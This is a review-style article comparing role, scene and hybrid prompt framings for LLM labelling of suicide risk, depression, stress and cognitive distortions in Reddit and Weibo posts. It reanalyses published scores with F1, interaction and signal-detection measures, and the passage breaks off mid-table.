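# Role, scene and hybrid prompt framings in LLM classification of mental health text

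## Psychological labelling and the ways of framing the request

Psychological text classification sorts written language by what it suggests about the writer's mental state. A program assigns a label to a post, message or interview transcript, such as stressed or not stressed, minimal or severe depression, or high or low suicide risk. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, mostly with posts from Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, because people write there about distress they may never take to a clinic. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies and noted that few had evaluated the models in real healthcare settings.

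Older classifiers learned the task from hundreds or thousands of labelled posts, and labels from clinically trained people are expensive. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offered a way to avoid that expense because they can label text from a description of the task in ordinary words. The wording of that description therefore matters. Many researchers add a sentence before it telling the model that it is a psychologist, that the text comes from social media, or both, in the hope of getting better labels.

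### How a language model works as a classifier

*Mental-LLM* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical prompt with four parts: the text of the post, an optional specification, a question such as "Is the poster stressed?", and an output constraint such as "Only return yes or no". The model computes which words are likely to follow the prompt and produces a few of them, which the researchers read as the label.

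In zero-shot labelling, the prompt contains no labelled examples and the model's parameters stay unchanged. A few-shot prompt adds some labelled posts as a pattern to follow. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters using labelled examples of the task.

A classifier trained on two labels can return only one of the two, whereas an LLM can return any text. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that models with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, often failed to answer in the required format. An LLM's output is also partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so one prompt can yield different labels for the same post on two runs. The answer also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In *Prompt engineering for digital mental health*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and colleagues (2024) warned that framing alone can change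 a model's predictions, and cited work in which LLMs were sensitive to the choice between "severe" and "very severe".

### Four versions of one request

*Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets* (Qi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest set of wordings, comparing four versions of one request on the same Chinese posts. Its worked example asks the model to identify cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought, such as generalising from a single failure, that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. The prompts are in Chinese, and the quotations here are the paper's translations.

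| Framing | Wording | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | "Please perform a multi-label classification task", then the list of 12 distortions | Basic |
| Role | "Assuming the role of a psychologist with professional psychological experiences" | Role + Basic |
| Scene | "Given the user ID *u* and the associated posts on social media" | Scene + Basic |
| Hybrid | The scene wording, then the role wording | Scene + Role + Basic |

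The four prompts cover every combination of including or omitting a role and a scene. The request and the list of labels stay the same, so a systematic change in the labels a model assigns must come from the added words. This makes it possible to measure the effect of the role and the scene separately, and to test whether using both has more effect than the two separate effects combined. Qi and colleagues averaged five runs of each prompt, in most cases at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, to reduce the influence of chance. The differences they found were mostly small and varied from model to model.

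Other papers separate the framings less clearly. Xu and colleagues also list four versions, but one wording of their psychologist prompt is "As a psychologist, read the post on social media and answer the question", which also states where the text comes from. When they compare this prompt with a combined one, they are comparing two hybrid framings, one wordier than the other. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modular Prompt Design for Emotion and Mental Health Recognition*, use "an expert system specializing in mental health analysis" as their persona instead of a psychologist, and add a sentence on its skills. Findings about "the persona prompt" in different papers may therefore concern rather different wordings.

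The role and the scene sentence serve different purposes. Qi and colleagues added the role to stress the need for psychological expertise. An LLM's training text includes clinical writing along with a great deal of everyday chat, and naming a psychologist is meant to make the answer draw more on the clinical material. Kim and colleagues argue that recognition needs specialist knowledge, since psychiatrists help to label sensitive datasets such as those on suicidal thoughts, and that an expert persona may draw this knowledge out. The scene sentence is meant only to "eliminate ambiguity", as Qi and colleagues put it. For example, "I can't do this any more" can mean something different in a song lyric than in a personal post. Hybrid framing combines the role and the scene in the hope that both effects exist and add up.

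There are also reasons to doubt that the added sentence helps. Apart from the user ID, it is identical for every post, so it carries no information about which posts are dangerous, and it does not explain what "high risk" means. If it helps, it must change how the model processes the post, and that change could just as well make the classification worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that casting the model as a psychologist may produce "hyper-vigilant" answers, in which the model reports distortions that are not in the text. Their evidence is thin, since the outputs they examined came, by their own account, from a prompt with two examples per category and no role sentence.

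### How common the additions are

Kim and colleagues searched three databases for papers that use LLMs to recognise emotions or mental states, and kept 30 that gave examples of their prompts. Fourteen dealt with emotion and 16 with mental health. Two of the researchers then broke the 54 collected prompts into components and counted the components.

Of the 54 prompts, 22 (41%) gave the model a role, and 15 described the nature or source of the text, which corresponds to scene framing. Only 11, half as many as gave a role, supplied knowledge about the task, such as a definition of the disorder, and seven included worked examples. These figures are a rough guide, since some papers contributed several prompts, the search stopped in 2024, and papers that did not report their prompt wording are excluded.

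These framings are popular but have had little testing. Priyadarshana and colleagues tabulated 17 studies by their use of examples and step-by-step reasoning, but did not include a column for role or scene. *Menta*, a four-billion-parameter model from December 2025, runs on an iPhone and labels posts for stress, depression and suicide risk. Zhang and colleagues describe prompts that all put the model in the role of a psychologist and say that the post comes from social media, so every prompt is hybrid. They varied the number of examples from zero to four and compared prompting with fine-tuning. They did not test a version without the role, so their experiment does not establish whether the role raised accuracy, lowered it or had no effect.

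### The shared datasets and their labels

The same few public datasets turn up in study after study.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit | 3,553 segments of Reddit posts | Stress or no stress | Crowd workers, at least five per segment |
| DepSeverity | The same Reddit posts as Dreaddit | Four levels of depression, minimal to severe | Human annotators; accounts of who they were differ |
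| SDCNL | 1,895 Reddit posts | Suicidal, or depressed without suicidal thoughts | Forum of origin, then automatic correction; one account says manual |
| CSSRS-Suicide | Posts by 500 Reddit users | Supportive, indicator, ideation, behaviour, attempt | Four practising psychiatrists |
| SOS-HL-1K | 1,249 Weibo posts | High risk (601) or low risk (648) | Three annotators with backgrounds in clinical psychology or counselling |
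| SocialCD-3K | 3,407 Weibo posts | One or more of 12 cognitive distortions | The same three annotators |

Turcan and McKeown (2019) labelled Dreaddit by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers decided whether the writer of each segment was expressing stress and felt negatively about it, regardless of what the workers themselves thought of the situation, and the majority vote became the label. The workers were unanimous on 39% of the segments. On another 32%, the majority was three in five or smaller. Fleiss's kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. Some of what counts as model error on Dreaddit therefore reflects disagreement among the workers.

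Published accounts differ on where the DepSeverity labels came from. Xu and colleagues report two annotators who followed DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues credit the organisers of eRisk, a research competition on detecting risk online, and Chen and colleagues describe experts labelling with Beck's Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire.

SDCNL has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues say that people labelled its posts by hand. But *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* (Haque, Reddi and Giallanza, 2021), which introduced the method behind it, describes an algorithm that clusters the posts and uses the clusters to correct labels when its confidence is high enough. According to Zhang and colleagues, each post was first labelled by the forum where it appeared.

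CSSRS-Suicide has the strongest clinical basis. Psychiatrists judged each user's posts as a whole, using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical scale of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. But the dataset is small. Xu and colleagues' test set has 100 users, six of them at the level "attempt", so classifying one of those six differently changes the result for that level by 17 percentage points.

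Qi and colleagues collected both Weibo datasets from comments on the "Zoufan" blog, where people in distress are known to gather. They searched for words such as "suicide" and "despair" and removed encouraging messages, so even the low-risk posts come from a distressed group. A fifth of the data was labelled twice, and agreement was high, at 0.82 for suicide risk and 0.78 on a related scale for cognitive distortions. A licensed psychologist settled the remaining disputes. The distortions are very unevenly distributed, with 1,961 posts showing "labeling and mislabeling" and 16 showing "emotional reasoning".

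The labels in all six datasets are judgements of a text, and none of the datasets records what happened to the author. Someone whose post is labelled "low risk" may have died a week later, and "attempt" in CSSRS-Suicide means that psychiatrists saw evidence of an attempt in what the person wrote. A model that matched every label would reproduce the annotators' judgements, but this would not show that it could predict suicide.

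### Scoring the labels

Suppose annotators have marked 20 out of 100 posts as high-risk. Classifier A flags 28 posts and is right about 16 of them, so it misses four high-risk posts and raises 12 false alarms. Classifier B flags 16 posts and is right about 12, so it misses eight high-risk posts and raises four false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly high-risk, and recall is the share of high-risk posts that the classifier catches. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which drops sharply if either is low. The high-risk F1 is this score computed for the high-risk class alone.

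| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, high-risk | 16/28 = 0.57 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Recall, high-risk | 16/20 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| High-risk F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.825 | 0.775 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The low-risk class scores 0.89 under A and 0.93 under B, which pulls both averages up. Micro-F1 pools all decisions across classes. When each post gets exactly one label, it equals the share of posts labelled correctly, which is 84 out of 100 under A and 88 out of 100 under B. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of each class. Under A, recall is 80% for high-risk posts and 85% for low-risk posts. Under B, it is 60% for high-risk posts and 95% for low-risk posts.

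The two classifiers have the same high-risk F1, but B has higher micro-F1 and macro-F1, and A has higher balanced accuracy. Reporting only one of these metrics therefore involves a choice about what counts as good performance.

Accuracy and high-risk F1 can both be misleadingly high for a classifier that gives every post the same label. If 80 of 100 posts are low-risk, labelling them all low-risk gives an accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance level for two classes. High-risk F1 is inflated in this way when high-risk posts are common. In SOS-HL-1K, nearly half the posts are high-risk, so labelling every post high-risk would give an F1 of about 0.65.

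In SocialCD-3K, each of the 12 distortions is a separate yes-or-no decision on every post, so micro-F1 no longer equals the share of posts classified correctly and mostly reflects the common distortions. Macro-F1 gives emotional reasoning, with 16 posts, the same weight as labelling, with 1,961, so one or two correct guesses in a rare category can shift it noticeably.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

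F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, though they affect people very differently. A miss leaves someone at risk without the call or appointment that a flag would have prompted, and probably no one notices the error at the time. A false alarm takes a reviewer's attention and may send an unwelcome welfare check to someone who was only venting. If there are enough false alarms, staff stop trusting the flags. In the example, A raises eight more false alarms than B but makes four fewer misses, so A is the better choice if one miss is worse than two false alarms. For suicide risk, a miss seems easily that much worse.

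When high-risk posts are rare, each additional one found comes with far more false alarms. If both classifiers kept their error rates on a platform with a million posts, of which one in a thousand is high-risk, A would find 800 of the 1,000 high-risk posts and B would find 600. But A would raise about 150,000 false alarms against B's 50,000, roughly 500 extra for each additional high-risk post found. A framing sentence that makes a model quicker to flag might therefore suit a crisis line, where every writer has already asked for help, but be unworkable for a platform that scans everybody.

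## Experiments that vary role and scene together

Two studies have compared basic, role, scene and hybrid prompts on mental health text. *Mental-LLM* covers English posts, mostly from Reddit, and Qi and colleagues worked with Chinese posts from Weibo. Both first appeared in 2023, and the newest model in either is GLM-4, from 2024. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores can't be used to judge how well a current model labels suicide risk. It still matters whether a framing that helps one model on one task also helps another model, or the same model on another task.

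### Six models on six English tasks

Xu and colleagues tested six models. Alpaca and Alpaca-LoRA are small, with 7 billion parameters each. Both use Meta's LLaMA as their base model and the same training data, but Alpaca-LoRA's training changed only a small set of added parameters. FLAN-T5 has 11 billion parameters and is designed for well-defined tasks, whereas the others are designed more for dialogue. The remaining three are LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

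Each model made yes-or-no judgements of stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide risk, and also rated depression on four levels and suicide risk on five. The researchers worded the framings and the question in several ways and averaged the balanced accuracy across these wordings. Chance is 0.5 for the yes-or-no tasks, 0.25 for the depression levels and 0.2 for the suicide risk levels.

The table gives the change from the basic prompt, averaged over the six tasks, in percentage points.

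| Model | Scene | Role | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | +2.1 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Alpaca-LoRA | −2.5 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| LLaMA2 | +1.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The mean change in score across all models, tasks and framings rounds to 0.0. Among the 36 pairings of six models with six tasks, scene framing raised the score in 22, role framing in 18 and hybrid framing in 15. The even split for role framing is roughly what one would expect if the added sentence had no systematic effect on accuracy.

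Changes on individual tasks were much larger than changes in the averages. The role raised GPT-4's score on the four-level depression rating by nearly 7 points and lowered its score on yes-or-no depression by 3.5, although GPT-4's averages differed little between prompts. These two tasks use the same posts and annotations, and differ only in that the yes-or-no version merges mild, moderate and severe into one class. Each of the four prompts gave GPT-4 its best score on at least one task: the basic prompt on yes-or-no suicide risk, the scene on five-level suicide risk, the role on stress and four-level depression, and the hybrid, narrowly, on suicidal thoughts.

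The paper's main results table has a row for each model's best zero-shot prompt on each task. Xu and colleagues picked that prompt by its score on the test posts. Because the basic prompt is one of the four candidates, the best score can never be lower than the basic score, so this row would show gains even if the framings differed only by chance.

LLaMA2's loss on stress classification is unlikely to be due to an odd test set, because adding both the role and the scene lowered its balanced accuracy by about 14 points in two separate datasets. On the Dreaddit posts, it fell from 0.720 with the basic prompt to 0.658 with the scene, 0.617 with the role and 0.584 with both. On SAD, which contains about 6,000 short messages by crowd workers, the corresponding figures were 0.704, 0.650, 0.567 and 0.560. But LLaMA2 also had one of the largest gains in the study, nearly 11 points from the scene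 on five-level suicide risk.

FLAN-T5 went the other way on SAD. Hybrid framing took it from 0.692 to 0.767 there, after costing it more than 5 points on Dreaddit. SAD's messages resemble texts from a phone and did not come from social media, so a sentence saying that they did was false. The scene sentence alone still raised FLAN-T5's score by almost 5 points. Whatever caused that gain, it was not accurate information about where the text came from. (FLAN-T5's basic score on SAD also varied a good deal with the phrasing of the question, so part of the gain may be luck.)

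Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by the type and size of the model. They think that models specialising in dialogue can use the extra information but FLAN-T5 cannot, that larger dialogue models use it better than small ones, and that GPT-4 gains little because it already has the knowledge the framing would supply. The claim about GPT-4 weakens the explanation, because it can now fit a large model whether or not that model gains. The two Alpaca models are also hard to explain this way. They have the same size, base and training data, yet the scene raised one's score by 2.1 points on average and lowered the other's by 2.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca-LoRA's lighter training may have limited its grasp of context.

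Alpaca-LoRA was a poor classifier without role or scene wording, with balanced accuracy of 0.571 on stress and 0.548 on yes-or-no depression. With the role or the hybrid prompt, both scores fell to exactly 0.500 for every wording, apparently because the added words led it to give every post the same label.

### The outlier behind GPT-3.5's gain

GPT-3.5 has the best results in the table, mostly because of one task, classifying suicidal thoughts in SDCNL. Its score there rose from 0.460 with the basic prompt to 0.576 with the role, 0.618 with the scene and 0.632 with both, a gain of 17 points.

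GPT-3.5's starting score averaged 0.460, which is below chance. The standard deviation was 0.163 across phrasings of the question, which included "Does the poster want to suicide?" and "Is the poster likely to suicide?", so at least one phrasing must have scored under 0.4. One likely cause is answers that matched neither label, since these count as errors for both classes. Adding any framing reduced the standard deviation to 0.02 or less. The extra sentence seems to have prevented a failure that a better-phrased question might also have prevented. Even after the gain, GPT-3.5 scored slightly below GPT-4 with the basic prompt (0.644).

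Leaving this task out changes the averages a great deal. Over the other five tasks, GPT-3.5's average change is −0.1 points with the scene, +0.2 with the role and +1.3 with both. The mean change over all models and framings drops from zero to −0.4. Framing raised SDCNL scores by an average of 3.2 points across the six models, but by only 0.8 without GPT-3.5, which weakens the broader claim by Xu and colleagues that framing helps more with suicide than with stress or depression.

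Similar recoveries occurred on Red-Sam, another set of Reddit posts labelled for depression. GPT-4 rose from 0.434 with the basic prompt to 0.511 with the hybrid, and GPT-3.5 rose from 0.454 to 0.506. GPT-4's gain of 7.7 percentage points is among its largest, but both models went from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

GPT-3.5's largest loss came on yes-or-no suicide risk in CSSRS-Suicide, where role framing cut its balanced accuracy from 0.570 to 0.477, while hybrid framing raised it to 0.617. Only 25 of the 100 test users belong to the no-risk class, so each of them counts for 2 points of balanced accuracy. Five more errors among them would be enough to produce GPT-3.5's 9-point loss, and three would be enough to produce GPT-4's 6-point drop with the hybrid prompt on the same task. Neither result is good evidence that a psychologist role makes suicide labelling worse.

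### Psychologist prompts that mention social media

Every psychologist prompt in *Mental-LLM* also mentions social media, as the table shows.

| Prompt | Mentions social media | Names a psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No, though the yes-or-no questions refer to "the poster" | No |
| Scene | Yes | No |
| Role | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid | Yes, twice | Yes |

Even the basic prompt implies part of the scene, because a "poster" is someone who posts online. Only the questions about levels avoid this, by asking about "the person". One of the two hybrid wordings also asks the model to consider the writer's mental well-being, which is an instruction about what to look for and belongs to neither framing. So the "role" column in the results shows the joint effect of a role and a short scene, and the hybrid column shows the effect of a role, a longer scene and sometimes this extra instruction.

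Comparing the role prompts with the scene prompts comes closer to isolating the effect of the psychologist, because both mention social media but only the role prompts name a psychologist. All six models had lower average scores with the role prompts, by between 0.2 points for GPT-4 and 1.7 for LLaMA2. The hybrid prompts allow a second comparison, because they open with the same sentence as one of the scene prompts and then add the psychologist. Five of the six models did worse with the hybrid prompts than with the scene alone, by up to 2.1 points, and GPT-3.5 did better by 1.4. These differences are small and the wordings do not match perfectly, but the study contains no sign that a psychologist role improves the average score once the prompt identifies the text as a social media post.

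The four-level depression rating is a possible exception. GPT-3.5 scored 0.642 with the role prompt and 0.543 with the scene, and GPT-4 scored 0.656 and 0.590, but the four smaller models did worse with the role prompt. Grading severity may draw on clinical knowledge that a yes-or-no question does not, and a role might help bring out that knowledge. If so, the role prompt should also help on the five-level suicide risk rating, but GPT-4 scored lower there with the role prompt (0.396) than with the scene (0.441).

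In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the scene had the best record of the three framings, but it failed to raise the score in 14 of 36 pairings and lowered the average for two of the six models. These results don't support the claim in their guidelines for practitioners that "adding contextual information about the online text data is always helpful". The researchers had compared the strategies only on the four models that gained from framing overall, leaving out the two whose scores fell.

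### The same four prompts in Chinese

Qi and colleagues kept the role and the scene apart, but their design has small flaws. The scene sentence also includes an instruction to answer "based on the post content". The hybrid prompt always puts the scene first, so the experiment cannot show whether order matters.

For suicide risk, the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two models from the Chinese GLM family, ChatGLM2-6B (6 billion parameters) and GLM-130B (130 billion), on 250 posts. The table shows the zero-shot high-risk F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the best prompt for each model in bold.

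| Model | Basic | Role | Scene | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48.07 | 46.15 | 53.01 | **53.74** |
| GLM-130B | 69.52 | 70.02 | 69.40 | **72.20** |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.42 | **68.59** | 65.76 | 66.95 |
| GPT-4 | 71.72 | 72.10 | **73.39** | 72.30 |

The hybrid framing worked best for both GLM models, the role framing for GPT-3.5 and the scene framing for GPT-4. The role raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points but lowered ChatGLM2-6B's by 1.9. The scene raised ChatGLM2-6B's score by 4.9 points and made almost no difference to GLM-130B or GPT-3.5.

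This table also contains the best evidence for adding both sentences, since the hybrid beat the basic prompt in all four models, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. For someone who could not test the prompts, the hybrid would have been the best choice for this task. But the gain was largest for the least usable model and smallest for the most accurate one. GPT-4's best and worst prompts differed by 1.67 points, a difference that Qi and colleagues did not find statistically significant.

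The role and hybrid prompts slightly raised GPT-4's high-risk F1 but slightly lowered its macro-F1, from 58.3 to 57.8 and 58.2 respectively. Only the scene prompt improved both measures. GPT-3.5 scored 65.4 with the basic prompt, about what a program would score by labelling every post high-risk, so its gains are over a weak baseline.

The second task was to identify which of 12 cognitive distortions a post contains. GLM-4 had replaced GLM-130B by the time the researchers ran this task, and ChatGLM2-6B could not produce answers in the required format. The table gives micro-F1 in per cent on 682 test posts.

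| Model | Basic | Role | Scene | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 25.38 | **28.59** | 24.93 | 27.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | **12.06** | 11.10 | 11.03 | 11.18 |
| GPT-4 | **26.61** | **26.61** | 25.62 | **26.61** |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in both tables, so each model's results can be compared across the two tasks. For GPT-3.5, the role was the best framing on suicide risk, but all three framings scored below the basic prompt on distortions. GPT-4 did best with the scene on suicide risk and worst with it on distortions. Choosing the best framing on suicide risk and reusing it on distortions would have lowered either model's score by about a point.

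GPT-4's labels changed with the framing, even though three of the prompts had the same F1. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 found 59.7% of the distortions that the annotators had marked, and 17.1% of the distortions it reported were correct. With the hybrid prompt, it found 56.4%, and 17.4% of its reports were correct, so the two changes offset each other in F1. The scene had a much stronger effect, with GPT-4 finding only 42.7% of the distortions while the share of correct reports rose by barely a point. Of the three tied prompts, the hybrid had the lowest macro-F1, at 20.7 compared with 23.0 for the basic prompt.

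All of these scores are too low to be useful. No zero-shot prompt reached a micro-F1 of 29%, and the framings differ by only one to three points. Assigning every post the most common label, "labeling and mislabeling", would give a micro-F1 of about 53%, based on the number of posts the paper lists for each distortion. The paper also reports an average of 1.71 labels per post, which does not fit those counts. If that average is right, the figure would be about 42%.

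In the preprint, Qi and colleagues concluded that the best strategy varies with the model and the task, but also that setting up the situation well tends to be beneficial. The distortion scores contradict the second conclusion, since the scene sentence lowered micro-F1 for every model tested. In the journal version, they are more cautious and call the gains from prompt design "limited and unstable".

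The two studies disagree on the models they share. For GPT-3.5, hybrid framing had the best average in English, and role framing was best for suicide risk in Chinese. For GPT-4, scene framing scored highest on suicide risk in Chinese, but in English it made no difference on suicidal thoughts and slightly lowered the score on yes-or-no suicide risk. The studies differ in language, labels, wording and measure, so these results can all be correct, but they don't show practitioners which framing to use.

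### Why the effects do not add up

The clean separation in the Chinese prompts allows a further calculation. If the role and the scene work independently, the gain from the hybrid prompt should equal the gain from the role plus the gain from the scene. The difference between the actual and the expected result is called the interaction:

interaction = hybrid − role − scene + basic

For GPT-4 on suicide risk, the interaction between role and scene is 72.30 − 72.10 − 73.39 + 71.72 = −1.47. The role alone added 0.38 points and the scene alone added 1.67, so the two together would have added 2.05 if their effects were additive, but they added only 0.58. The next table repeats the calculation for all four models, in percentage points of high-risk F1.

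| Model | Role alone | Scene alone | Expected from both | Actual with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | −1.9 | +4.9 | +3.0 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| GLM-130B | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.2 | +0.3 | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

A negative interaction means that the role and scene sentences interfere with each other or have overlapping effects. For instance, both might lead the model to treat the text as a sincere account of distress, so the second sentence would add little. But the hybrid did worse than the best single framing for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which overlap alone would not explain. Adding the scene to the role lowered GPT-3.5's score from 68.59 to 66.95, and adding the role to the scene lowered GPT-4's from 73.39 to 72.30. Both models lost part of the gain from the single framing.

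When the interaction is positive, the role and scene sentences together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The clearest case is GLM-130B, whose score moved by no more than half a point with either sentence alone but rose by 2.7 points with both. A researcher who had tested the sentences only separately would have dropped both and missed the model's best prompt.

An interaction can be an artefact of the scale, because F1 does not rise evenly as errors fall. But each model's interaction has the same sign in accuracy as in F1, at −1.9 for GPT-4, −1.8 for GPT-3.5, +2.5 for GLM-130B and +2.9 for ChatGLM2-6B. Chance is a bigger concern, because each interaction combines four measured scores. If the errors in those scores are independent and of similar size, the interaction's error is about twice that of a single score.

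This split between model families, with the GLM models gaining from the combination and the GPT models losing, does not carry over to the distortion task. There the interaction is +1.1 for GPT-3.5, +1.0 for GPT-4 and −0.5 for GLM-4, so it changes from negative to positive for both GPT models. A positive interaction does not mean that the hybrid helped. For GPT-3.5, the role and the scene each lowered the score by about a point, and together they lowered it by about one point instead of two. For GPT-4, adding the role only cancelled the loss from the scene.

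Testing a role and a scene separately does not show how they will perform together. Prompt writers therefore need to test all four versions on the model and task they will use, and repeat the tests if either changes.

### What exists on newer models

A search found no study that tested the same four prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which ran the six tasks from *Mental-LLM* on five small models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. It used a scene prompt, a mental health expert prompt and a combination of the two, but no basic prompt, and it reported one score per model and task without separating the framings. Its zero-shot results therefore compare the small models with each other but do not show whether any of the role or scene sentences helped. *Cognitive-Mental-LLM* (2025) also reuses these datasets, but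 it compares styles of step-by-step reasoning and does not vary role or scene.

Two studies from 2026 test "context" on more recent models, though neither uses the word to mean a scene sentence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models, up to GPT-5, on estimating the severity of people's post-traumatic stress disorder from recorded accounts by 1,437 people. The researchers gave one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, different kinds of background one at a time. One kind, which they call study context, comes close to a scene because it describes the study in which the person was speaking.

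When the model gave a single severity score without worked examples, study context raised the correlation with the participants' own questionnaire scores from 0.443 to 0.470 and cut the average error from 11.0 to 9.7 points. With three worked examples in the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.439 to 0.404 and the error barely changed. When the model rated four groups of symptoms separately without examples, the correlation stayed about the same and the error dropped by almost 2 points. Study context thus improved the general level of the scores more than the ranking of people. The comparison has no role condition, and estimating a score is a different task from choosing a label, so it fills at most part of the gap.

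*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed suicide risk in Chinese group chats on Telegram with more than 40 models. In its "without context" test, the models saw only the person's suspicious messages, without the surrounding conversation. In prompts with worked examples, removing the context lowered macro-F1 from 72.0 to 69.2 for GPT-5 and from 76.4 to 73.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3.5-Plus lost about a point, and GLM-5.1 gained one.

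Those figures give a rough scale for judging the effect of a scene sentence. The segments contain 19 messages on average, and the missing ones can show whether "I want to die" is about a lost game or the writer's life. Removing them lowered these strong models' scores by about 3 points at most. A scene sentence gives no such information about any particular writer. If adding one changes a current model's score by as much, the change more likely comes from the model assigning the serious labels more or less readily overall than from it understanding individual posts better.

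## What the error counts show about noise and caution

A framing can raise a model's high-risk F1 by helping it tell high-risk posts from the rest, or by making it more likely to label any post high-risk. Separating these effects requires the number of high-risk posts each prompt caught and the number of false alarms it raised, because F1 combines them. Qi and colleagues did not publish these counts for their suicide risk test, but they can be calculated from the published averages. The calculations below are not from their paper.

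### From percentages to posts

The test set has 250 posts, and the recall figures imply that 124 of them are high-risk. For example, the three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 had recalls of 71.77%, 72.58% and 73.39%, which correspond to 89, 90 and 91 of 124 posts. That leaves 126 low-risk posts, and the number of false alarms can be worked out from the accuracy figures. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GLM-130B, the counts calculated this way reproduce the published precision to within a tenth of a percentage point.

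The table compares the basic prompt with the best framing for each GPT model. The counts are averages over five runs, so some are not whole numbers.

| Model and prompt | High-risk posts caught (of 124) | False alarms (of 126) | Posts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic | 109.4 | 101.0 | 210.4 |
| GPT-3.5, role | 119.2 | 104.4 | 223.6 |
| GPT-4, basic | 118.4 | 87.8 | 206.2 |
| GPT-4, scene | 121.0 | 84.8 | 205.8 |

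With the role framing, GPT-3.5 caught about 10 more high-risk posts and raised about 3 more false alarms. With the scene framing, GPT-4 caught about 3 more high-risk posts and raised 3 fewer false alarms. These changes are small compared with the errors that remain. Both models flagged more than 80% of the posts, although only half were high-risk, and even with its best framing GPT-4 flagged two thirds of the low-risk posts.

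### Flagging every post

A program that labelled all 250 posts high-risk would have a high-risk F1 of 66.3%. GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower with the basic prompt (65.4%) and only 2.3 points higher with the role prompt (68.6%). GPT-4's best result was 7 points higher than the program's.

An extra flag can raise the expected high-risk F1 even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. High-risk F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of high-risk posts. One more flag adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct. It therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. For GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt, that threshold was about 33%. Of the 40 or so posts it left unflagged, 37% were high-risk, so flagging them all would have improved its score.

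The same property gives a cautious model a low F1. ChatGLM2-6B flagged only 66 posts with the basic prompt, and its high-risk F1 of 48.1% was far below that of GPT-3.5. Yet it labelled 60.8% of the posts correctly, compared with 53.8% for GPT-3.5. The F1 gap between these two models mostly reflects the fact that GPT-3.5 flags more posts.

### Separating discrimination from the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures the two effects separately. It assumes that every post provides some amount of evidence of danger and that the classifier flags the post if this amount exceeds an alarm threshold. High-risk posts provide more evidence on average than other posts, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their spread, and 0 means that the classifier can't tell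 them apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of the alarm threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the classifier leans towards flagging posts, and a positive c means that it leans against it.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas. In them, H is the share of high-risk posts that the classifier flags, and F is the share of low-risk posts that it flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96.

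d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt, H is 109.4/124 = 0.882 and F is 101.0/126 = 0.802. Their z values are 1.19 and 0.85, so d′ is 0.34 and c is −1.02. The role raised d′ to 0.82 and lowered c to −1.36, so GPT-3.5 separated the posts better and flagged more readily. For GPT-4, the scene raised d′ from 1.18 to 1.53 and lowered c from −1.10 to −1.21.

The next table gives the change from the basic prompt for every model and framing.

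| Model | Framing | Catches | False alarms | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | Role | −1.6 | +4.0 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Scene | +10.0 | +10.6 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
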